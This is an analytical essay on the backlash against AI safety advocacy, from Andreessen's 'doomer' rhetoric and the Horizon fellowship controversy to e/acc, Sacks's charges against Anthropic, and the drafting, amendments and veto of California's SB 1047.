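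Andreessen first uses "doomer" for people who expect AI to kill everyone, then for people who worry about hate speech and misinformation, and later for those who expect automation to destroy jobs. The label therefore covers both the people who signed the pause letter and the bias and discrimination researchers who disliked it.

The essay's main political argument compares AI regulation to Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they sincerely believed it was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from the ban because it removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's comparison, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if licenses protected a few approved companies from startups and open-source developers. He argues that the bootleggers tend to win because they are cynical and the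 Baptists are naive. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers supported it as a way to deal with banks that were "too big to fail," but the same banks grew much larger after it passed.

A licensing rule could protect big companies from competition, because a company as rich as OpenAI can afford a license more easily than a startup can. But that depends on the rule's terms. Altman asked the Senate to exempt startups and the open-source community, and a law with that exemption would give big companies little protection, except against startups that wanted to build their own frontier models.

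Andreessen adds that anyone who receives a salary or grant to foster panic is probably a bootlegger as well. He writes that AI safety experts, ethicists and risk researchers are "paid to be doomers." By this standard, nobody who studies a danger professionally could be believed, and neither could a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI. The essayist Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, followed a link that was supposed to show a university paying people to attack AI. He found a Stanford project whose researchers had reported many benefits of AI and some causes for concern.

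The essay also describes people concerned about AI risk as an apocalypse cult whose members call for airstrikes and nuclear war. Yudkowsky had written about both, but the signers of the pause letter had asked for a six-month pause, and the extinction statement proposed no policy.

### The policy fellows in Washington

Four months later, reporters produced much better evidence about who was paying for AI safety work. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described a fellowship program at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had effectively created in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. More than a dozen AI fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led on AI legislation for Majority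 Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing law, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

The fellowships were a small part of the funding. Open Philanthropy had given the think tank RAND more than $15 million that spring for research on AI and biosecurity, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy also had ties to the companies that new rules would cover. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. One of Open Philanthropy's program officers sat on Anthropic's board. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared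 a home with her brother Dario.

The people who replied disagreed about what these facts meant, but none disputed the facts themselves. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows might help write laws that could benefit their backers. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the program had no policy goals, did not assign fellows to offices and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said that the program would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

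The harshest critics in the article were not accelerationists. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write a White House document on AI and civil rights, wanted more action on the harms of existing AI. They feared that talk of extinction would use up Congress's limited attention. Like Andreessen, Raji also argued that only a few companies could meet licensing requirements, which would entrench them.

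Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, replied that rules for frontier models would impose costs mainly on rich companies and give an advantage to startups building less dangerous systems. Both sides have a point, because such a rule would burden a small company only once it crossed the threshold to compete with the leading developers. Anthropic's own position did not fit the accusation well. Co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners." Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment into his philanthropic work.

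The allegation of influence was therefore accurate, and some of the complaints about disclosure were fair. Zwetsloot would not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, had sent a licensing proposal to about 40 congressional staff members and asked other recipients to keep his name and the document off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not yet final. But nobody showed that a fellow had changed a bill to benefit Anthropic or OpenAI, and the senators' offices that answered said their members or senior staff made the decisions.

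Four days after the article appeared, Lazzaro (2023) told readers of a Fortune newsletter that the organization was "covertly wielding influence across Washington." "Covertly" was an exaggeration, since Horizon had published its fellows' biographies on its website, where the original reporters found some of them. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* revived the subject in 2025, putting the seed grant at $2.9 million and extending the argument to chip export controls. The complaint had come largely from researchers who wanted stricter rules on existing AI, but it had become useful to opponents of regulation in general.

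### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Some board members had ties to effective altruism, and accelerationists assumed the board wanted to stop the company from building more powerful AI. Eight hours after the firing, the entrepreneur Christian Lewis called it the "doomer terrorist opening salvo" in a post. The attempt to remove Altman failed, and one leading accelerationist said nobody would ever trust doomers again.

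Dodds found a different explanation. A person familiar with the board's thinking said that existential risk had played little role, and that the members feared Altman was amassing power and escaping their supervision. Employees had accused him of dishonesty and sometimes psychologically abusive behavior. Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" in his conflicts with the board but denied manipulating it.

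This evidence is not conclusive, because an anonymous source close to the board has an obvious reason to make its decision look ordinary. But the accusation that the board acted out of fear of extinction rested on little more than its members' associations. Outsiders used the doomer label to explain the decision before any facts were available. The label probably damaged the advocates anyway, by making a dispute over whether a chief executive was accountable to his board look like proof that people with a high p(doom) would wreck a company if given power over it.

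### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

By October 2025, the version of the label that alleges a hidden interest had reached the White House. 404 Media reported that Jack Clark of Anthropic had published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature" and urging companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, responded on X on 14 October by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or a few companies in it, gets regulators to serve its interests. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

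Clark called the attack "perplexing," according to The Decoder, and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, the LinkedIn cofounder and a Democratic donor, defended the company. A week after Sacks's post, Amodei stressed that he agreed with Vice President Vance that the country should make the most of applications that help people (*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, 2025). He said that Anthropic wanted a single federal policy but had supported a California safety bill because Congress was too slow, and that the bill had a threshold that kept it from stifling startups (*Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, Nextgov, 2025).

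Sacks was right that Anthropic both warned about AI and supported laws on it. A company that already spends heavily on safety also loses less from a safety law than a rival that does not, so Anthropic's support was not necessarily selfless. The rest of his charge is much weaker. Rules that exempt startups are unlikely to drive them out of business. It also makes little sense to blame one company for the states' interest in AI, since by a16z's own count that autumn, state and federal legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills, many of which had nothing to do with catastrophe. Sacks offered no evidence of what Anthropic's leaders privately intended beyond the fact that they might gain.

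He was still making the accusation in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). By then, a fellow critic had also blamed Amodei for making the public's view of AI very negative and thereby causing some of the opposition to data centers. If that critic is right, the warnings turned people against the AI industry rather than the advocates.

### After the attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that his backpack contained a document listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives, and that he had written posts about existential risk. Over about two years, he had also posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group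 seeking to halt the development of advanced AI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and intimidation. Within two days, police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, over a shooting at the house.

The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* treats the two incidents as one wave of violence by the doomers' followers. It argues that people who judge actions by their consequences and expect extinction have no principled reason to stop at petitions once petitions fail. It accepts that the groups' condemnations were sincere but says they do not answer this argument. It concedes that investigators had not confirmed a motive. It also misnames the Center for AI Safety.

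The first suspect did have a link to the ideas of the AI safety movement, but 34 chat messages do not show that anyone in the group encouraged him. The philosophical argument proves less than its author thinks, because a person can expect a catastrophe and also expect that firebombing a house will not prevent it, will harm people and will discredit everyone trying to prevent it legally. Yudkowsky's notorious sentence about airstrikes concerned governments enforcing an international agreement, which is frightening but does not justify private violence.

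Some advocates had used careless language. The Center for AI Safety had parted ways with John Sherman, its newly hired public engagement director, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He later said he regretted the wording. But Transformer found that AI safety insiders rebuked the attack, while much of the online applause came from ordinary social media users who generally disliked AI executives. People who applauded because Altman is a billionaire are not doomers in any useful sense. Almost three years before the attack, Andreessen had written that AI risk was the kind of cult that could end in violence, so the attack confirmed an accusation opponents were already making.

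### What effective accelerationism claims

The first seemingly organized opponents of the doomers appeared before the public had heard of doomers. In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release and ten before the pause letter, a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, on Twitter. He later admitted that the announcement was partly a joke, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, but the name was a deliberate jab at effective altruism. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that he was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian quantum computing engineer who had founded the startup Extropic.

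Verdon's philosophy starts from the thermodynamic principle that energy in a closed system spreads out until none of it can do useful work. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter therefore tends to form structures that speed up this process, and that life is one of them because it consumes energy and copies itself. Verdon concludes that humanity's purpose is to use ever more energy and spread to the stars, which requires ever more powerful intelligence. He counts capitalism as one form of such intelligence and expects the next to be artificial general intelligence, an AI that equals or surpasses people at any task. He believes delay would leave humanity stuck on one fragile planet.

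England's theory is contested, and even if it is correct, a tendency in matter does not give anyone a duty to help it along. Many e/acc supporters ignore the physics. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that e/acc means curing the problems of progress with more progress, because growth creates the resources to fix any damage it does. Economists have made this respectable argument about many technologies. AI safety advocates answer that it assumes a society can recover from each mistake, which would be impossible after extinction.

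The founders also did not reject all safety work. Another founder, who writes as Bayeslord, said he did not want to see one more tweet claiming that e/acc opposed alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. He considered this research valuable engineering and just wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose." On this account, e/acc mainly opposed basing policy on fear, and opposed anyone who would use that fear to control the technology.

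The early movement was not partisan either, and its supporters split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll. It attracted well-known technology figures such as Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, as well as many people who did not work on AI. The New Atlantis attributes its growth partly to a decade of public hostility toward the technology industry, which had left many people in it tired of apologizing, and partly to surprise that the leaders of AI companies were now warning about their own work. The surprise was a direct response to the warnings of 2023, but the frustration with public hostility would have existed without any AI safety movement.

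The accelerationists may also have provoked their opponents. In March 2023, the musician Grimes told e/acc's founders in an online discussion that they were "freaking people out," causing panic at nonprofits and making people agitate for regulation. This is only one person's observation, but it suggests that each side could see the other as the aggressor and that both may have been partly right.

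### From memes to registered groups

Malcolm Collins, an activist for higher birth rates, looked into e/acc hoping to find allies. He told Dodds that it seemed to have no conferences, meetings or foundations, only memes, blog posts and a loose network of people. An engineer soon organized a gathering of about 65 people, and in November 2023 hundreds attended a San Francisco club night that Verdon's company cosponsored, under banners reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE." Grimes performed there and said that she deeply disagreed with the movement's ideas. The online network and these parties did not yet amount to a counter-mobilization.

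Andreessen gave the movement a manifesto and, eventually, an institution. In October 2023, he published the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, which declared that technology could solve every material problem and that preventing AI from saving lives was "a form of murder." It named existential risk among the bad ideas he wanted to defeat. The murder charge has the same structure as the warnings he despised, because he too asks the public to weigh a huge number of future deaths that nobody can yet count and blames them on the people who stand in the way.

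People from accelerationist circles then created the Alliance for the Future, a registered advocacy group. The group is a counter-mobilization in the strict sense, though its existence doesn't show that it had much influence. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, claims that safety proposals turned e/acc into a political force.

Andreessen Horowitz, which had far more money, built a policy program around what it calls "Little Tech," meaning startups as opposed to giants such as Google. McCune (2025), who leads the firm's government affairs, writes in *The Precautionary Empire* that advocacy groups funded by large philanthropic networks and established corporations use fear and doomsday scenarios to shape laws that favor the incumbents. He says that resisting these groups is "exactly why we built our policy and political program."

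This is the clearest statement by an opponent that AI safety advocacy provoked a lasting organization, but there is reason to discount it somewhat. McCune wrote it two years after the surge, and a lobbyist gains by presenting his own campaign as self-defense. He also cites legislators' habit of treating all new technology like the social media giants and their belief that founders are already rich. The program covers cryptocurrency and manufacturing as well as AI, and AI safety advocacy plainly wasn't what made the firm fight cryptocurrency regulators. His examples of bad AI bills include California's AB 1018, which concerns automated decisions about people and has little to do with extinction. The commercial explanation accounts for these parts of the program better than the alarm explanation does.

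McCune's case for startups still deserves consideration, because lawyers and audits cost a five-person company a much larger share of its income than they cost Microsoft. He therefore wants laws to punish harmful uses of AI rather than restrict its development, and he wants regulators to have to show that a rule is necessary. Punishment after the fact works well for fraud, where a victim can go to court, but less well for a weapon or an uncontrolled system that could kill many people before a court could act. McCune also cites the closure of more than 1,000 community banks since Dodd-Frank as a warning, although small American banks had been closing and merging for decades before the law passed in 2010.

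McCune's complaint about well-funded advocacy networks applies to his own side too. Transformer reports that Andreessen has dismissed communication about AI risk as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money." It also reports that the industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future, had raised more than $75 million. Both movements depend on a small number of rich donors, but that alone doesn't show which of them is right about AI.

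Established companies were organizing in Washington at the same time. By the spring of 2024, IBM and Meta were leading a loosely coordinated campaign that included Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who had called for regulation in 2023 because advanced AI "freaked" him out, was by then saying that being scared was not enough. He wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent. His change of mind suggests that frightening but vague warnings weakened the case for regulation even with a sympathetic legislator, although they may also have been what first got his attention.

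A yearly count of the organizations that lobby Congress on AI would not reliably measure this mobilization. The count could be made from 2022 onward using the disclosures that lobbyists must regularly file, but these list the issues they work on without giving their positions. Anthropic, a safety nonprofit, a hospital chain that wants insurers to pay for AI diagnosis and a company that opposes all AI rules would each add one to the total. A single meeting would also count as much as a year-long campaign. And because ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, a later rise would fit the commercial explanation as well as it fits provocation by advocates. A better measure would separate organizations by what they asked for and check whether each had lobbied on technology before the warnings began.

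### A politically safe target

Sacks's choice to target effective altruists seems odd at first, because they generally like technology and many of them work in AI. Politicians who want to protect jobs or keep children away from chatbots are often much more hostile to the industry. Leicht asks why the "tech right," the technology investors and executives allied with President Trump, attacks effective altruists more.

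He gives some weight to old quarrels within Silicon Valley and to mistakes and overreach by the safety movement. But he thinks people underrate a third reason, effective altruists' lack of a faction in the Republican Party. He says there are "no AI safety senators." The tech right advises the president and raises money, but it does not bring him many voters, so it avoids quarrels with Republicans who do. Sacks can attack effective altruists without endangering his position, but if he dismissed worries about jobs or teenagers' mental health as scornfully as he dismisses worries about frontier models, powerful Republican legislators would start to question his place near the president.

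The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly circumstantial. In his essay, Andreessen mocked people worried about jobs along with everyone else. Sacks's attacks were narrower, and they came after the tech right had joined a governing coalition that included many people with that worry. The explanation fits this contrast, but these are two different men, and Andreessen's essay shows that the hostility began before the coalition existed. Leicht's claim about senators is also slightly oversimplified. Politico reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican, had joined Blumenthal in 2023 in a framework that would require licenses for advanced AI. But Hawley's main concerns were workers, children and corporate power, so he was more an ally on one proposal than a member of the movement.

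If Leicht is right, the public attacks on "doomers" make AI safety advocates seem more responsible for the opposition than they were. A politician who fears a costly child-safety rule may still aim his speeches at effective altruists, because his own party will not defend them. Advocates would not change his choice of target by softening their language, but they would by gaining Republican allies, because he would then be attacking members of his own coalition.

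## California's SB 1047 and its veto

California's Senate Bill 1047 was the AI safety movement's first serious attempt in the United States to turn its warnings into a law with penalties. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Wiener rewrote the bill several times, so we can see which opponents changed their minds once he removed the provisions they disliked.

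### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to "covered models," defined as models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further, would have become the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds could have risen only with inflation.

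The bill dealt only with "critical harms," which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted, but harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

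Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol described how the developer would test for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it would use and when it would shut the model down. The developer could largely design the protocol itself, but had to follow it and publish a redacted copy. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to check the identity of any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

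The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so Meta would not have had to disable copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. But Meta would still have had to consider other people's modifications before release, because its protocol had to address them and its duty of care extended to "derivatives" of the model. Taken literally, the definition of a derivative excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, which was probably a drafting error, since cheap fine-tuning was one of the main worries.

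Liability rested on "reasonable care," the usual standard in American negligence law. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, these limits were about $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages and ask a court to stop a violation.

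Under the bill, developers could not prevent employees from reporting a violation or a dangerous model to the state, or punish them for it. The protection extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the state's regulations under the law, with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry and experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety.

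### What the amendments removed

The spring version was much harsher. The California Legislature's text of 16 April covered models based on their computing power or comparable performance, regardless of cost. A developer could escape most duties only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or came close to one. It had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes a slightly earlier version, which let the attorney general ask a court to have a model deleted and required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices.

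Some of the bill's early drafting was bad. Under the 16 May version, a company could alter another developer's model indefinitely without taking over any liability, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024). In June, Wiener narrowed the bill to very large models, clarified who was responsible for derivative models, and responded to open-source developers' complaints about shutdown requirements, according to MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*.

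The largest changes came on 15 August, in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Nathan Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, lists what went:

- The Frontier Model Division. An existing agency took over its most important duties.
- The penalty of perjury.
- Civil penalties for violations that had caused neither harm nor an imminent risk.
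- The requirement of "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe enough, which became reasonable care.
- The uniform price schedules.
- The explicit mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies a court could order.
- The duty to specify tests in detail before training began.

The amendments also guaranteed that nobody who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would count as a developer. A few changes made the bill stricter, requiring companies to publish their protocols and audit reports and the state to write binding rules for auditors.

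The bill's final text limited penalties to cases where critical harm was imminent or had already happened, but it did not put the same limit on court orders to stop a violation. Brookings slightly overstates the change when it says the attorney general could now sue only in those cases. Anthropic, which had asked for the change, noticed that the limit did not cover court orders and was still uneasy about it.

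### From February to the final votes

According to a New York Times report quoted in Astral Codex Ten, Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. The blog supported the bill and based most of its account on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, so the account is well informed but partisan.

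Three groups sponsored the bill, which in California usually means they help write it and lobby for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the political arm of the nonprofit behind the extinction statement. Encode Justice, the youth group, had called for licensing in 2023. Economic Security California Action, a progressive organization, wanted the benefits of AI to be shared widely. It contributed CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster, and argued for the pricing rules. Astral Codex Ten describes the result as a deal that combined two wish lists. The deal gained the bill a useful ally, but it also gave cloud companies a reason unrelated to safety to oppose it.

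At the first hearing, on 2 April, the organized opponents were nine business associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress. About 40 organizations supported the bill, many of them AI safety groups and small AI companies. The Center for AI Safety quoted its extinction statement in support. The opponents did not respond to that statement in the passages that the committee's staff reproduced. They argued that the bill would entrench large companies and conflict with federal policy, and they cited President Biden's executive order as evidence that the federal government was already dealing with the problem. This ordinary lobbying had little effect, and the Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024).

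The campaign grew much larger after that vote. Wiener's open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), lists the letters, podcasts, social media posts and website that Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the startup incubator Y Combinator had used to attack the bill by 1 July. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports that more than 130 startup founders joined Y Combinator in a letter that said the bill's vague language could "kill California tech." Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* also lists the Alliance for the Future, the group that grew out of the accelerationist movement, among the bill's opponents.

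The timing fits fairly well with the explanation that opponents mobilized against specific proposals. Andreessen had been denouncing "doomers" since June 2023, but his firm's public campaign against the bill came when it had passed one chamber and might become law. Opponents also drew on the older quarrel with "doomers," however. When someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with ties to effective altruism, Y Combinator's president, Garry Tan, replied, "EA just doing EA things," according to Fortune (2024).

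The large technology companies were quieter and mostly relied on letters and trade groups. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic all either lobbied against the bill themselves or belonged to groups that did, though it notes that companies don't necessarily agree with every position their trade groups take. An Assembly analysis listed IBM as opposed, Google as opposed unless amended, and Meta as having "concerns."

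In early August, the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton came out in support of the bill, and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former Google Cloud chief scientist, came out against it, The Markup reported. Members of Congress cited Li's article against the bill in a letter to Newsom, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, cited Li and the letter when she opposed it. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members in its own letter, as *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the opponents' campaign, points out. Newsom could have taken these objections as independent judgments, though they drew largely on Li's article. Neither the article nor the politicians who relied on it mentioned that Li had founded an AI startup with money from a16z.

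Most of the politicians who publicly opposed the bill were Democrats. Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August, and Ro Khanna issued a statement on 13 August. Their opposition, like Newsom's veto, is hard to reconcile with the partisan explanation.

Anthropic changed its position the most. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made a list of changes. The company wanted the state to require developers to write safety plans and be honest about them, and to hold a developer responsible if a catastrophe happened and the developer's plan had been poor. It did not want officials to judge the plans in advance, because nobody yet knew which precautions worked. It said it had found many ambiguities in its own safety policy when first applying it to a product.

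A month later, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and its own proposal, and that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs. It was still unhappy about the customer checks, the 72-hour deadline and the breadth of the whistleblower rules. The letter was carefully hedged, but some newspapers and supporters treated it as an endorsement.

Other opponents still objected to the bill after it was amended. Four days after the amendments, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged Wiener's efforts but said substantial problems remained with the bill's basic construction. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), on behalf of a business coalition, called the bill "fundamentally flawed" and said no amount of clarification could fix it. Ghaffary (2024) reported for Bloomberg that OpenAI, Y Combinator and a16z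 all had registered lobbyists working on the bill when it went to the governor.

Supporters gained allies too, including Elon Musk, whose endorsement embarrassed opponents who had described the bill as the work of interfering Democrats. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed it, although some actors seem to have cared more about AI copying their voices than about catastrophe. In September, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter of support, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

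Both sides also claimed public support. The pro-regulation AI Policy Institute ran three polls of Californians on the bill. Opponents released a poll whose wording, in Astral Codex Ten's paraphrase, practically told respondents that the bill would devastate innovation. In a later poll, which used a neutral description that people from both sides had agreed on, Californians supported the bill by 62 percent to 25 percent. This poll is the most trustworthy, though very few respondents can have known about the bill before hearing the description. The result still makes it unlikely that widespread public opposition drove the campaign against the bill.

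The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the vote as 49–15, while FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* records 48 votes in favor. The Senate approved the amended version a day later by 29–9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. This version was weaker than the one the Senate had passed in May, but eight more senators voted against it.

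That is a problem for the simplest version of the proposal explanation, in which concessions calm the opponents they are meant for. A defender of the explanation can reply that the concessions came only two weeks before the vote, after the opponents had spent their money and taken public positions. The bill also kept the duty of care and the responsibility for derivatives, which mattered more to a company like Meta than the perjury clause did.

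### The claim that founders could go to jail

Y Combinator's letter said that software developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." The claim came from a clause in the bill's spring versions that required developers to sign certain statements to the state under penalty of perjury.

Brookings explains that to prove perjury in California, a prosecutor must show that a person willfully stated something as true while knowing that it was false. A founder who mistakenly expected her model to be harmless would have committed no crime, but she might have if her tests showed that the model could help make a biological weapon and she then certified the opposite. Under the April text, a developer that made a good-faith error about an exemption remained in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing the training and stopped operating the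 model until it met the other requirements.

In a more careful version of the complaint, some critics worried that an ambitious prosecutor could threaten a company he disliked with a perjury charge, even if a conviction was unlikely. This was a reasonable concern about a clause that did little for safety. After the August amendments removed the clause, the bill created no new criminal liability.

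Y Combinator's version of the claim was therefore false, and it later became outdated too. But the bill's sponsors had made it an easy claim to make. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, argue that the bill attracted so much criticism partly because its first version included provisions it didn't need, such as the perjury penalty. Without that penalty, committed opponents would have found another slogan, but perhaps not one that frightened startup founders as much.

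### The other main objections

Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the bill would burden startups because it applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost. Li warned about harm to "budding coders and entrepreneurs." Under the final text, the startup claim was wrong about direct duties, since hardly any startup spends $100 million training a model or $10 million fine-tuning one. The concern had been more reasonable in April, when the threshold depended only on computing power and performance. Because computing power gets cheaper, a threshold with no minimum cost would eventually have covered smaller companies.

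Startups could also suffer indirectly, because many build products on free open-weight models and Meta might decide that releasing its next one was too risky. Li said that the shutdown duty would destroy open-source AI, whose developers cannot recall a released model. Brookings finds this claim harder to judge than the others. An amendment of 20 June had already limited the duty for derivatives, including unmodified copies, to those the developer controlled. But it still applied the duty to "a covered model" without that limit, and the ambiguity remained until the August amendments.

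Even then, the open-weight developers had a legitimate complaint. Brookings cites evidence that a determined person can strip the safeguards from a leading open-weight model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If such a model had a dangerous capability, a jury might well decide that releasing it was unreasonable. Supporters correctly replied that existing negligence law already creates this liability risk, but the bill would have had little point if it added nothing to that law. Its purpose was to make companies hesitate before releasing a dangerous model, which would have burdened open-weight developers more than others.

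Researchers at Caltech objected that nobody can prove every possible use of a model is safe. They had misread the bill, which at the time of their letter required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean practical certainty. But the April draft had required excluding the possibility of a hazardous capability, which was much closer to what they described, and critics who had read that draft could easily miss the change.

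Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* describes a broader question that ran through the whole debate, which was whether the law should hold the system or the person who used it responsible when an AI causes harm. Many opponents wanted to punish the user. Anthropic answered that an AI company can train its model to refuse, while a laptop maker has no realistic way to prevent misuse. Supporters added, persuasively for the harms the bill covered, that a terrorist group won't obey a California rule about how it may use a model.

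OpenAI argued that AI safety was a matter for the federal government and that a state law would create legal uncertainty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. Wiener said he would support a federal law but that Congress was slow to regulate technology, and Anthropic also doubted that Congress would act in time. One supporter asked in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211* whether OpenAI would support an identical bill in Congress. If it would not, it must also have objected to the bill's content.

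The accusation that the bill was a plot by big AI companies to shut out competitors weakened over the summer, as Google, Meta and OpenAI all came out against it. Musk's company xAI supported the bill and Anthropic became mildly favorable, which left two possible beneficiaries, but both were smaller than the opponents.

### Newsom's reasons and what others made of them

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted several of the supporters' arguments. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and said that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. His main objection was to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a "false sense of security," because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous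 or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large model.

Together, these points amount to a preference for regulating uses of AI, and Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous month. Supporters found the reasoning hard to take seriously because Newsom objected that the bill left out small developers, when its loudest opponents had complained that it might cover them. Astral Codex Ten says that nobody actually held Newsom's view. That is a little unfair, since a law based on computing power would miss a small model trained on dangerous biological data. But such a gap is usually a reason to broaden a bill, and Newsom did not propose covering small models.

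Astral Codex Ten prefers to explain the veto by donor influence. Ron Conway, a technology investor, had given $200,000 to help Newsom defeat a recall campaign in 2021 and had organized other technology figures against it. He and other wealthy opponents of SB 1047, such as Tan and Reid Hoffman, reportedly lobbied against the bill. This shows that people with access to the governor wanted a veto, but not that he vetoed the bill in return for their past support. The blog's sources were also supporters of the bill who had just lost, so their account may be biased.

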